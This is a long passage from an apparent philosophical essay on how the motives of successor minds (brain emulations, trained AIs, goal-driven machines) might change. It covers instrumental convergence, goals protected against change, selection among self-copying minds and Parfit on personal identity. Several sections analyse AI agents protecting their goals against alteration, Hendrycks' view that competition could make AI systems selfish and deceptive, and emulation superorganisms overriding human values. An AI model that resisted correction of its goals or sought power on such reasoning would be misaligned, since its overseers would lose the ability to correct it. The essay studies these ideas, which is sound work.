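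If the operators of a sand-counting machine offered to delete it and run an exact copy on a faster computer, it would accept at once, because it has no inherited fear of deletion and the copy would count more sand. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a similar case, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the more capable one can take control.

The machine's apparent curiosity would also have limits. In standard models, the value of information is the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with and without it, so information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. The machine might study tides closely but would never wonder about dinosaurs. It might even give up intelligence it no longer needed. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then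 digests part of its own brain.

People often want wealth partly for status. A machine whose final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach wouldn't mind owning less than others, and would give away everything it owned if that finished the count sooner.

### Whether the thesis follows from decision theory

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict what a superintelligence will do, we need to know the drawbacks and risks of each option as well as the benefits.

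Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what she wants. He represents her desires by giving each possible outcome W a number D(W), which is higher the more she wants it. He treats the numbers as random and independent, with the same average for every outcome. Sia then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if Sia does A. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one would bring her more resources.

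With three or more options, though, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution with spread σ, our uncertainty about an act's expected utility has this spread:

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

An act with a certain result has a spread of σ, while a coin toss between two results has a spread of about 0.71σ. The wider spread makes the certain act more likely to be either the best option or the worst.

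Over a series of decisions, Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose there are ten possible prizes, and she can either take today's and end the game or wait for tomorrow's. Today's has a one in ten chance of being the prize she wants most, so she will wait nine times out of ten.

She tends to keep her present desires for a similar reason. Suppose she will later choose between a and b, and changing her desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she now prefers. She is comparing one random number with the larger of two others, and if all three follow the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three.

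Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. He describes a game in which an agent, Sia, can choose certain safety or play Russian roulette. Choosing safety ends the game, while surviving a round of roulette gives her the same choice again. Most plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires will often play. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

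Gallow's result depends heavily on the desires being random, which he assumes for the sake of argument. He acknowledges that training a machine for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. Many of the tasks people would give a powerful machine, such as curing a disease or running a company, take time and materials, so they would give it more reason to survive and gather resources than a random goal does. Some tasks would not. In another of his examples, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

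The one-off decisions Gallow analyses also leave out the main reason to want resources, which is to do better in later decisions. His sequential decisions include this reason but don't clearly favour seeking power. In an exchange about a draft of the paper, Gallow said that power-seeking plans have an advantage because there are more of them and a disadvantage because their results are less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

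Later work has mostly narrowed the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least an element of truth in it, but argues that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. A laboratory might give more power to an agent whose goal is to cure a disease, while a fleet of ships might give more to one whose goal is to count sand. The paper finds the thesis more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This suggests it would be more useful for predicting the behavior of a single dominant successor than that of one emulation among millions. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper casts doubt on whether existing accounts, based on probability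 or on fit, can support his conclusion.

### Whether a mind would protect its goals

Of the items on Bostrom's list, goal-content integrity, an agent's reason to protect its present final goals, holds up best under Gallow's analysis. An agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it still wants it later. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books has good reason to stop an arsonist from giving it the goal of burning them. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist even a harmless added goal, such as valuing checkers, because it would then play less chess. The argument applies only to final goals, since an agent should change its instrumental goals whenever it finds better means.

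In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon a final goal without being instrumentally irrational. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, failing to achieve it no longer means failing to achieve something the agent wants. So the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall painted and keeping the goal is necessary to finish it. Southan and his co-authors answer that she will fail to finish the wall only after she has lost the goal.

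Another commenter distinguished two ways of judging the future, which makes the disagreement clearer. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_t0 the agent's present values and V_t the values it will have at time t. The agent could try to maximise either of these:

1. E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], which judges every future moment by its present values.
2. E[Σ V_t(s_t)], which judges each moment by the values it will have then.

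The first kind of agent protects its goals, while the second would willingly give itself very easy ones. Southan says the paper's argument doesn't depend on any particular formula and isn't a prediction of what agents will do. He also grants that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals. But if rationality alone doesn't determine which formula an agent should use, we need to know something about a successor's make-up to predict whether it will protect its goals.

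People seem to judge some changes to their motives by how they would feel afterwards, and others by what they care about now. A child who hates olives doesn't mind growing up to like them, but a father who learned that he would stop caring about his daughter would be horrified, even if he knew that he wouldn't mind afterwards. An emulation would probably start out judging changes in the same way, and would resist losing its affections more strongly than losing its tastes.

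### Four reasons to change a goal anyway

Bostrom names four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals, the first of which is signalling to others. If others can see what an agent wants, changing its goals can change how they treat it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a case in which an agent adds a desire for retribution, even to its own detriment, and reveals that desire to deter attackers. Jealousy can have a similar effect in people, because betraying a jealous partner is riskier. An emulation that could open its code to inspection might make itself jealous to deter a partner from leaving, or prove that it had deleted its jealousy to attract one.

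Other people's preferences about a successor's motives can in themselves be a reason to change or keep those motives. Bostrom allows for frustrating such preferences as well as satisfying them. A widowed emulation might reduce her grief because her children can't bear to see it, or keep it to spite an employer who wanted her cheerful.

An agent can also have preferences about its own goals. A man who is ashamed of his jealousy may want to be glad that his wife has friends. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion.

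The last exception concerns storage. An agent has reason to delete a goal if storing it takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever affect anything. An emulation that will never meet a snake might delete its fear of snakes to save memory. Some of the unused motives in Ćirković's argument could disappear this way, but probably not many, because working out how to delete a fear safely from a copied brain might take more resources than keeping it.

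### Gandhi's pill and a series of small edits

Writers on AI often illustrate goal-content integrity with Gandhi. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not now want anyone to die, even though he would be quite content after taking it. If he judged the choice by the desires he would have afterward, he might accept, provided that he would have plenty of people to kill, but almost nobody thinks he would reason that way.

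A series of small changes is harder to refuse. Suppose an emulated father finds that worrying about his daughter distracts him from his work. He rates his affection for her at 100, and each available edit would lower it by one point and improve his concentration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self whose affection is x values a change to y as follows:

V_x(y) = 2(x − y) − (x − y)²

Suppose a father can edit his mind to concentrate better, but each edit reduces his affection for his daughter, which starts at 100 points. He values an edit by subtracting the loss of affection from the gain in concentration. The loss grows faster than the gain as edits get larger, because he would hardly notice a small change, while a large one would make him a stranger to her. A one-point edit is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so he accepts it. His affection is now 99, and he values the next edit from there, so it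 is also worth 1 and he accepts again. After a hundred such edits, each of which he approved, he feels nothing for his daughter.

The first self would have valued the whole change at 200 − 10,000 = −9,800, and would have rejected any total reduction of more than two points. The approvals of the separate edits don't imply that he would approve of the result, because each came from a different self, who measured the loss from a different starting point. If the second self had still measured the loss from 100, he would have stopped after the first edit.

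If the father expects each later self to accept the next edit, he should refuse the first, because accepting it amounts to choosing the final result. If he can bind his later selves to refuse further edits, he can accept one and stop there. An emulation could also store an unedited copy of itself, wake the copy after every ten edits and let it veto the next ten. Asking only the latest self would be much less useful, since Gandhi would also approve of the pill after taking it.

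The first self isn't always right. Many children would be dismayed by what they will care about at forty, but few adults think their childhood selves should have had a veto. People sometimes change their values because they have learned something, and the father's formula doesn't account for that.

### Desires about desires

The father in this example knows exactly how much he cares about his daughter, which real people don't. Bostrom suggests that we often let our final goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are. We also change them on purpose. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. They may want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent and accept that their goals will change.

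The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. The drinkers in the Copenhagen semaglutide trial were probably similar, since all of them sought help for a habit that many must also have wanted to continue.

People who want to be rid of one of their own desires are a hard case for goal-content integrity, because the argument doesn't settle which desire they should protect. If a man wants to drink but also wants to be sober, keeping the first desire makes him more likely to drink tomorrow and less likely to be sober. Protecting the second-order desire seems right for the drinker, but if a man wanted to be rid of his tenderness because his father had taught him to despise it, many people would hope he stayed tender.

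Omohundro expects that a mind able to edit itself will first study itself in detail and make its goals explicit. This would be sensible for an emulation too, but it could be risky if the emulation found only some of its goals. For example, an emulated woman who had never noticed how much she enjoyed being needed might leave that off a list of her values, then edit herself to fit the list.

### Pearce's proposal to redesign pleasure and suffering

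In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce proposes changes that many people might accept. He expects humans to remain biological, as in case A, but to use software to help them rewrite their own genes, including those that affect mood and motivation. He expects parents to choose genes that raise their children's hedonic set-points, the levels of happiness to which people tend to return after good or bad events. He thinks people could eventually make unpleasant experience physically impossible by removing its molecular basis.

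Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he already objects to killing. Most people with chronic pain or depression, by contrast, would accept a safe cure for reasons they already have. Fewer would agree to lose all unpleasant feeling, because they would also lose grief for their friends and guilt about hurting someone.

Omohundro's distinction between two kinds of machine goal helps explain the difference. A chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in an internal register of games won can change the number without playing, but doing so would not help a robot whose goal is to win real games. People have both kinds of desire. A mother wants to feel that her son is safe and also wants him to be safe. An edit that kept her calm whatever happened to him would satisfy only the first desire. She might more readily accept a higher set-point if her mood still fell when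 he was in danger, even if only from very good to fairly good.

Pearce's plan could easily turn into a series of small edits. He describes mice that learn better but also feel more pain after scientists gave them extra copies of the NR2B gene. A person who made the same change might then alter a second gene, SCN9A, to reduce the pain. Pearce admits that the factors to consider "soon snowball". Each edit could be a reasonable repair of the last one. Edits to mood would also affect how the person felt about making more, and someone who had become very contented might approve the next change mainly for that reason.

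He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on whether people want to change. Evolution left us with dispositions to violence and hostility towards other groups, which he calls "legacy malware", and he thinks keeping human nature as it is poses the biggest underlying threat to the future of sentient life. If he is right, the most urgent edits may be to people who don't want them. He asks how one might disarm a potentially hostile person, and contrasts ethics lessons with a tablet of MDMA (ecstasy), which briefly makes people affectionate. A violent man might be glad of a permanent version after taking it, but that wouldn't show he had agreed to it. Parents who choose a child's genes can't ask for the child's agreement, because the child has no earlier self to consult.

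## What competition among successors would select for

The motives common in a population can change even if no mind edits its own. If ambitious emulations make more copies of themselves than contented ones do, ambition will spread without any individual changing.

### Selection without genes

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) credits the biologist Richard Lewontin with the three conditions for natural selection that Torres also listed. Successors' motives would meet these conditions if the motives differed, copying preserved them, and some led to more copies than others.

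Emulations that could edit and copy themselves freely (case C) would meet all these conditions. They could come from different people or edit themselves in different ways. A computer can copy a mind's motives exactly, and a mind that liked having copies of itself would presumably make more of them.

For minds trained on human records (case D), heredity is less certain. Every running copy of a model has the same dispositions, but the company's next model may pick up different ones in training. The company also decides how many copies to run, so a model's wish to be copied would make little difference unless the model could act on it.

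A single sand-counting machine with no rivals (case E) would face no selection. But if many machines with different goals were copying themselves, selection would act on them. They would probably pass on their goals more reliably than animals do, since each would have reason to protect its goal from change. Ćirković's spaceship maximizer wins through this kind of selection.

Suppose that 1% of emulations want as many copies of themselves as possible and the rest don't, so that the odds of the eager copiers against everyone else are 1 to 99. If each round of copying multiplies those odds by w, then:

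odds after t rounds = (1/99) × wᵗ

| w | Round in which eager copiers pass half the population | Round in which they pass 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never |
| 1.001 | 4,598 | 9,195 |
| 1.01 | 462 | 924 |
| 1.05 | 95 | 189 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 23 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 |

Even a tiny advantage wins in the end, but how soon depends on the length of each round. If each round is a human generation of 25 years, 189 rounds would take more than 4,700 years. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. If each round took one day, 189 rounds would take about six months.

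The mix of motives doesn't change if everyone starts with the same motive or if a law makes everyone copy at the same rate. Under such a law, w is 1 and the eager copiers stay at 1%. Unreliable copying slows selection or stops it. With w at 1.05, if 2% of the eager copiers lost the motive in each round, their share would level off at 58%. If 5% lost it, the motive would die out, because the losses would outweigh the advantage.

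### Work without leisure

Bostrom says human nature is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium" because we don't try to have as many descendants as we could. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect us to evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception. Culture might have the same effect sooner, and he cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average.

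Emulations could multiply much faster than biological humans, because a copy needs no pregnancy or childhood. Their population would outgrow their resources. After a hundred doublings it would be about 10³⁰ times its original size, whereas colonists spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that grows only with the square of the time elapsed. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until few could afford another copy, much as Hanson expects for ems.

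Bostrom's story of the "mindless outsourcers" is one of two ways he imagines minds might adapt to this. Uploads learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that seldom does its accounts stops maintaining its own arithmetic and rents a module when it needs one. Later it rents language, and eventually a module that reads its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that keep all their own abilities are less efficient and gradually lose out. The survivors might be networks of very capable modules in which nobody is conscious.

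The process might stop early if modules work best in groups about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom allows for this but sees no strong reason to expect it, since the human arrangement may be best only for minds made of neurons.

In Bostrom's other scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", minds may stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and parenting benefited our ancestors, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they would still be useful. Even a little leisure could put a mind at a disadvantage. If one emulation works twenty-one hours while another works twenty and plays for one, and each makes copies in proportion to its hours of work, the first makes 1.05 times as many copies, so w is 1.05. The first could also match any improvement the second gets from rest by restarting from a copy of itself saved when it was fresh.

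Bostrom doubts that the need to signal fitness, which sustains the peacock's tail, would preserve much play or art among successors. An extravagant tail is hard to fake because only a fit bird can survive with such a handicap. But many animal displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. A mind that wanted to prove its abilities could let an auditor inspect it, which might take fewer resources than writing poetry. Some hard-to-fake signals also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying their wealth.

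Contraception let people keep sexual desire without reproducing. If Bostrom is right, competition among copies could do the reverse, and bring back the drive to multiply and take territory without the lust or the tenderness towards children that led our ancestors to do so. Ćirković expected posthumans to outgrow the urge to expand and keep our values. These minds would instead have that urge, the least attractive part of what evolution gave us, without our values. Their drive to multiply might not come from us, since few humans want descendants for their own sake.

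Playful minds could lose this contest without dying out. Suppose a population starts with 990,000 playful minds, whose number never changes, and 10,000 eager copiers, whose number grows by 5% a round. By round 189, the playful minds have fallen from 99% of the population to less than 1% of about 100 million. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the copiers would have used resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the playful minority could keep its property.

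### Whether affection would survive

In the transcribed talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) argues that competition need not destroy human values, because it produced them. A group whose members cooperate can usually beat individuals who fight one another. Affection and friendship help people form such groups, while anger and envy lead them to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring.

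Millidge also gives a reason to doubt that one type of mind would take over. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. When one kind becomes common, others evolve to counter it and its advantage shrinks, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. In the earlier calculation, w stayed at 1.05 however common the eager copiers became. If it fell to 1 as they approached 60% of the population, they would never displace the rest. That would preserve some variety, though the other 40% wouldn't necessarily be playful or kind.

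Bostrom agrees that love and play helped our ancestors, so the disagreement is about whether they would go on helping. Millidge lists conditions under which cooperative values evolve. Agents need roughly equal power and something to gain from one another. They have to communicate, and to remember who cheated. A simple example shows why memory matters. Suppose two emulations each gain 3 from an honest trade. One that cheats an honest partner gains 5, and if both cheat they gain 1 each. Nobody trusts a known cheat again. If δ is the chance, after each trade, that they will meet for another, their expected total gains are:

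- honesty: 3 / (1 − δ)
- cheating from the start: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Honesty yields more than dishonesty when the discount factor δ, the weight an agent gives to future gains relative to present ones, is more than one half. Fast minds with excellent memories and long lives might meet that condition easily, so they could well cooperate more than we do.

But a mind can do this calculation without liking anyone. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for agents that can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. Agents with enough computing power would no longer need the rule. If they could also read one another's minds, they might not need anger at cheats either. Millidge argues well that competition would preserve cooperation, but his case that it would preserve affection is much weaker. Emulations would at least begin with affection, and it might last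 as long as it didn't harm their work.

### Copies that die for one another

Cooperation could go much further among copies of one mind. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent software generally and compared such groups to social insects.

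A worker bee that dies defending the hive protects relatives that share many of her genes. An emulation shares far more with its copies, including every memory from before they separated. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of one woman, and deleting one would free the resources to make ten more. A group that accepts the deletion grows to 109, while a group that refuses stays at 100. If this happened repeatedly, the groups willing to make the sacrifice would soon outnumber the others.

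The woman would start with an ordinary fear of death, so selection would work against one of the strongest motives she had inherited. She might come to love her copies, but that need not make her any kinder to outsiders. Shulman thinks the abilities and internal coordination of such groups could increase the risk that they override human values, but might also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

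Millidge makes a similar point about empires. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would want the throne, but an AI could send a copy of itself. Very large groups might therefore hold together better than human states have. But he also thinks some members would begin to reproduce for their own benefit, which he calls "mind cancer". The calculation about eager copiers also applies within a group, so a superorganism would need some way to keep w at or below 1 among its members.

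### Colonists at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what selection would do to colonists spreading from star to star. He assumes that their values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that whoever reaches an empty star first gets it. Colonies grow and then launch "seeds", some of which survive to found new colonies. Near the front, where almost every star is still free, the expected number of new colonies from each old one is:

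G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources the colony has accumulated, minus those used to build a launching facility, C is the amount of resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey.

Hanson finds that G, the average number of surviving colonies that each colony founds, settles at 1 at the very front. If colonies there could usually found two others, some could send out seeds earlier, with fewer resources, or send them farther at greater risk. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until going any faster would leave colonies unable to replace themselves. A colony might then grow enormously and launch a million seeds, of which on average only one survives.

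A colony at the front that spent a tenth of its resources on music would found only 0.9 new colonies on average. If its descendants did the same, the expected number still at the front after fifty generations would be about 0.005. Hanson expects colonists who fell behind to hurry to catch up. He also expects colonists to leave large amounts of resources untouched because extracting them would take too long.

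The model describes what colonists do, but not why. A colonist that raced because it loved travel would do as well as one that wanted only to multiply. A civilization that wanted to create happy lives could also race first and create them once there was nowhere left to reach. Instructions to stop and build would add very little to a seed's weight, but every generation along the way would have to preserve them.

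The number of generations depends on the length of the journeys. *Space races* points out that settlements in Hanson's model are close together, which gives selection many generations to act. The paper's alternative is long-range colonization in a few generations, where the founders' motives would have a better chance of lasting.

### Breeding compared with wild selection

Boudry thinks it matters a great deal that people choose which AI systems to build. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *Philosophical Studies* to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies already subjects AI systems to natural selection, and that this will tend to make them selfish and deceptive. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions for selection hold but deny that selfishness follows.

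Like Drexler, they compare AI systems to domestic animals, mainly dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, but breeders have mostly selected them to be friendly. A dog that bites people may not get to breed. Boudry counts an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so he sees house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. In early 2025, he considered AI systems domesticated by this standard because people decided which models to develop and release.

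He also argues that ruthless companies need not make ruthless products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The comparison works best when customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. A deceptive AI system might hide its faults from buyers, or mainly harm other people. In a passage Boudry quotes, Hendrycks expects competition to make people hand more and more decisions to AI. If those included decisions about which systems to build and copy, the systems would become more like cats.

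The argument from domestication gives better reason to doubt that successors would be aggressive than to doubt that they would lose their leisure, because breeders also select for usefulness. An employer would have good reason to copy an emulation that never wanted a day off, so careful human selection could produce the all-work world without any wild competition. Boudry recalls an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it, and suggests that developers might aim for that degree of submission, at least in accepting shutdown. This may be sensible for a machine that never feared death, but an emulation that submitted so completely would have lost much of the person it came from.

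Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems might well evolve a lust for dominance if they competed in a truly Darwinian setting, where the most ruthless survived and reproduced. Self-copying machines with no owners would be in that position, and emulations that owned themselves might be too. Boudry's reassurance therefore applies mainly to case D, and only while people stay in control.

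### Coordination as a remedy

One of the two ways Bostrom sees to protect minds that enjoy life from being outcompeted is to prevent more single-minded rivals from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but new motives can also come from learning, enhancement or combining parts of different minds. The initial population would also already contain such rivals, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

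He prefers to change which traits competition favors. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their human interests. In the earlier calculation, a levy that reduced the eager copiers' output by one copy in twenty-one would lower w from 1.05 to 1. A heavier levy would make them dwindle.

People who value leisure could try to protect it with their own money, but Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Stronger rivals might rob them, and their own values might drift over time. Even if many people wanted playful minds to exist in the far future, each might leave it to others to pay for them.

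A single country could not keep up such a policy for long. If its neighbours didn't tax hard work, their economies would grow faster, and selection would act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code, if the code was widespread and included a way to enforce it.

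Hanson (2008) also thinks that our descendants' personalities will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He points out that in nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on any larger scale. In space, coordination would probably have to come before the race to colonize began, because no police force could catch colonists travelling at close to the speed of light. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on, and delaying large-scale colonization until this is possible.

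He admits that a singleton could increase other risks, such as a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Millidge hopes that a looser arrangement might be enough. If most AIs had decent, overlapping values, they would have strong reasons to band together against one that wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Such an alliance could deal with an obvious aggressor, but would find it harder to stop its own members from gradually giving up their leisure to keep pace with one another.

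## How much change a person could survive

An emulation might give up its leisure, and later its friendships, to keep pace with its rivals. It might become very unlike the person it was copied from, though there might be no day on which anyone could say that person had died. Whether that person has survived depends on what makes someone the same person at two different times.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) introduces the problem with an imaginary way of travelling to Mars. The traveller presses a button, and a scanner on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this would be the fastest way to travel, and others think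 the traveller would die. A faithful emulation (case B) raises the same question about a replica that is a program.

The replica is exactly like the traveller, but the puzzle is whether they are one person or two. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and if someone paints one red, it is still the same ball, though it looks different.

### Links and chains

Parfit starts from direct psychological connections. A memory connects a woman to the person who had the experience, and an intention connects her to the person who later carries it out. A desire, belief or trait connects her to her earlier self if both have it. Connectedness depends on the number of these connections. Parfit calls it strong if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

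Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Parfit (1973) defined it so that, unlike connectedness, it has no degrees. A woman who has forgotten a day in her childhood still has continuity of memory with it if on every day since she has remembered the day before.

Parfit needs a chain of strong connections because identity is transitive. If the child is the same person as the student, and the student is the same person as the pensioner, then the child is the same person as the pensioner. Strong connectedness isn't transitive. Parfit says he is strongly connected to himself yesterday but not to himself twenty years ago, although he is the same person as he was then.

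Suppose an emulated woman keeps 90% of her links over each decade of her own time, and that losing one link makes her no more likely to lose another. After n decades she has 0.9ⁿ of her original links left.

| Decades of her own time | Links left if she keeps 90% a decade | Links left if she keeps 70% a decade | Time outside, if she runs a thousand times faster than a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 4 days |
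| 2 | 81% | 49% | 7 days |
| 6 | 53% | 12% | 22 days |
| 7 | 48% | 8% | 26 days |
| 20 | 12% | Under 0.1% | 73 days |
| 44 | 1% | Almost none | 161 days |

At the 90% rate, she has fewer than half of her original links left at some point between the sixth and seventh decades. But at either rate she keeps at least 99.99% of her links from one day to the next, so the chain of links remains unbroken.

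The 90% rate is only an illustration, and a generous one. Parfit had lost more than half of his own links within twenty years, so by the same formula he kept less than 71% a decade. Real losses also come in clusters, because many plans and habits depend on a single attachment. A divorce or a careless edit could remove hundreds of links at once.

Parfit's psychological criterion counts her as the same person after forty-four decades, just as it does after one, if two further conditions hold. The chain must not branch, so that only one later person continues the earlier one, and it must have the right kind of cause. The narrow version of the criterion requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain, so an emulation would be a different person. The wider versions allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all, so a faithful emulation would be the original person if no one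 else also continued that person.

Parfit thinks we don't need to choose between these versions. He compares the replica to someone with artificial eyes that send the brain the same signals as natural ones. We could argue about whether this person really sees, but what they have is just as good as seeing.

### Two survivors and none

The comparison with artificial eyes works only if what we care about in survival can be something other than identity. Parfit argues for this in the chapter *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*. He imagines that surgeons put each half of his brain into the body of a different brother, and that both patients wake up psychologically continuous with him. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concludes that the best description is that neither is him.

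If a person's brain were divided between two recipients and only one half survived, that person would survive as the recipient of that half. The person's relation to each recipient is just as close when both halves survive, so the survival of the second half can't turn the outcome into something like a death, and Parfit says anyone who regards division as death has confused "two with zero".

Parfit calls what matters Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, whatever its cause. Personal identity is then R plus uniqueness. A critic could object that uniqueness is the part we value. Parfit answers that if he divided into two patients, the existence of the second would not change the intrinsic nature of his relation to the first, so it could add or subtract only a little value. He accepts that dividing would have practical drawbacks. If he most wanted to write a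 particular book, both patients would want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to defend the view that identity is what matters. On his account, two people were there all along and shared their early life, so each of them survives the operation. Parfit objected that the relation that matters would still hold where identity does not. If the two people are Ann and Beth, Beth's life after they separate has that relation to Ann's earlier life, because they shared it, but Beth's later life is not part of Ann's.

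In another version of the Mars story, the scanner damages the traveller's heart, leaving him a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica, who loves the traveller's wife, will look after his children and can finish his book. The traveller finds this only slightly consoling, but Parfit thinks he should find it about as good as ordinary survival. This is harder to accept than the claim about division, because the traveller will feel his heart fail and the replica won't. A man in pain may reasonably care about the few days since the scan, even if Parfit could say that they are all he loses.

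When somebody duplicates an emulation (case C), the psychological criterion implies that the original person has ceased to exist, but if Relation R is what matters, this hardly matters. Repeated copying weakens the relation. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, starting with a woman called Eve. Her immediate successors are as close to her as she is to herself tomorrow. The fiftieth in line, Quinquagesima, is continuous with Eve but has none of her memories, ambitions or peculiarities. She inherits general knowledge and abilities such as speaking and swimming, as does everyone else in the family. Parfit suggests that Eve call Quinquagesima a "descendant self" and keep the phrase "future self" for those with whom she still has direct links.

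Much of the motivation evolution gave us is common to most people, like the ability to speak or swim. If Quinquagesima fears death and enjoys company, that doesn't connect her with Eve more than with any other human being. A motive ties a successor to one particular person only if it is distinctive, such as love for a certain brother or an old grudge against a neighbour. So a successor could keep all the common human motives without being a continuation of anyone in particular.

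### A spectrum from one person to another

Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a range of imaginary operations. At one end, surgeons do nothing to Parfit. In the next cases, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, and he wakes up with apparent memories of Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. They replace more cells in each later case, and near the far end the person who wakes up is like Garbo at thirty in almost every way but has a few of Parfit's habits and desires. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter.

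The first person in the range is clearly Parfit and the last clearly isn't. If there must always be a definite answer to whether the person is Parfit, then at some point in the range, replacing a few more cells and making one more small change to his mind determines whether he lives or dies. No experiment could find that point. One patient would be the first to believe she was not Parfit, but we would have no reason to trust her belief.

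Parfit finds it harder to believe in a sharp line between surviving and dying than to accept that, in the middle of the range, "Am I about to die?" has no answer. He compares the question to one about a club that stops meeting. Years later, some former members start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules don't settle whether it is the same club, there is nothing more to know beyond who met and when.

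The argument assumes that a person's psychology depends on the brain. Parfit allows that this might have been false. If a soul carried our memories and character, surgeons might replace cell after cell without effect until, at some critical point, the person's memories and character changed all at once. That would be evidence for a sharp boundary, but what we know about brains gives us no reason to expect such a sudden change.

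The argument would also work with Garbo replaced by a posthuman mind that shares none of Parfit's memories, plans or affections. There would still be no sharp boundary between Parfit and his successor. The father who edits away his love for his daughter one point at a time has started along such a range. The lack of a boundary does not make him the same person as the mind at the far end, just as the lack of a smallest heap does not make one grain of sand a heap. Courts and insurers would still need a line, but they would have to choose it, much as legislators choose an age of adulthood.

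Many people can accept this about clubs but not about themselves. Parfit takes the difficulty from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Suppose a man is about to have an operation in the middle of the range, and the patient who wakes will be in agony. The man wants to know whether he will feel the pain. "Partly" seems to make no sense as an answer, since the patient will be fully conscious of it. Parfit admits that his view is hard to believe here, but he thinks the alternatives are even less believable. This is a fair argument, but the man's question still feels as urgent as before.

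### Animals, patterns and gradual replacement

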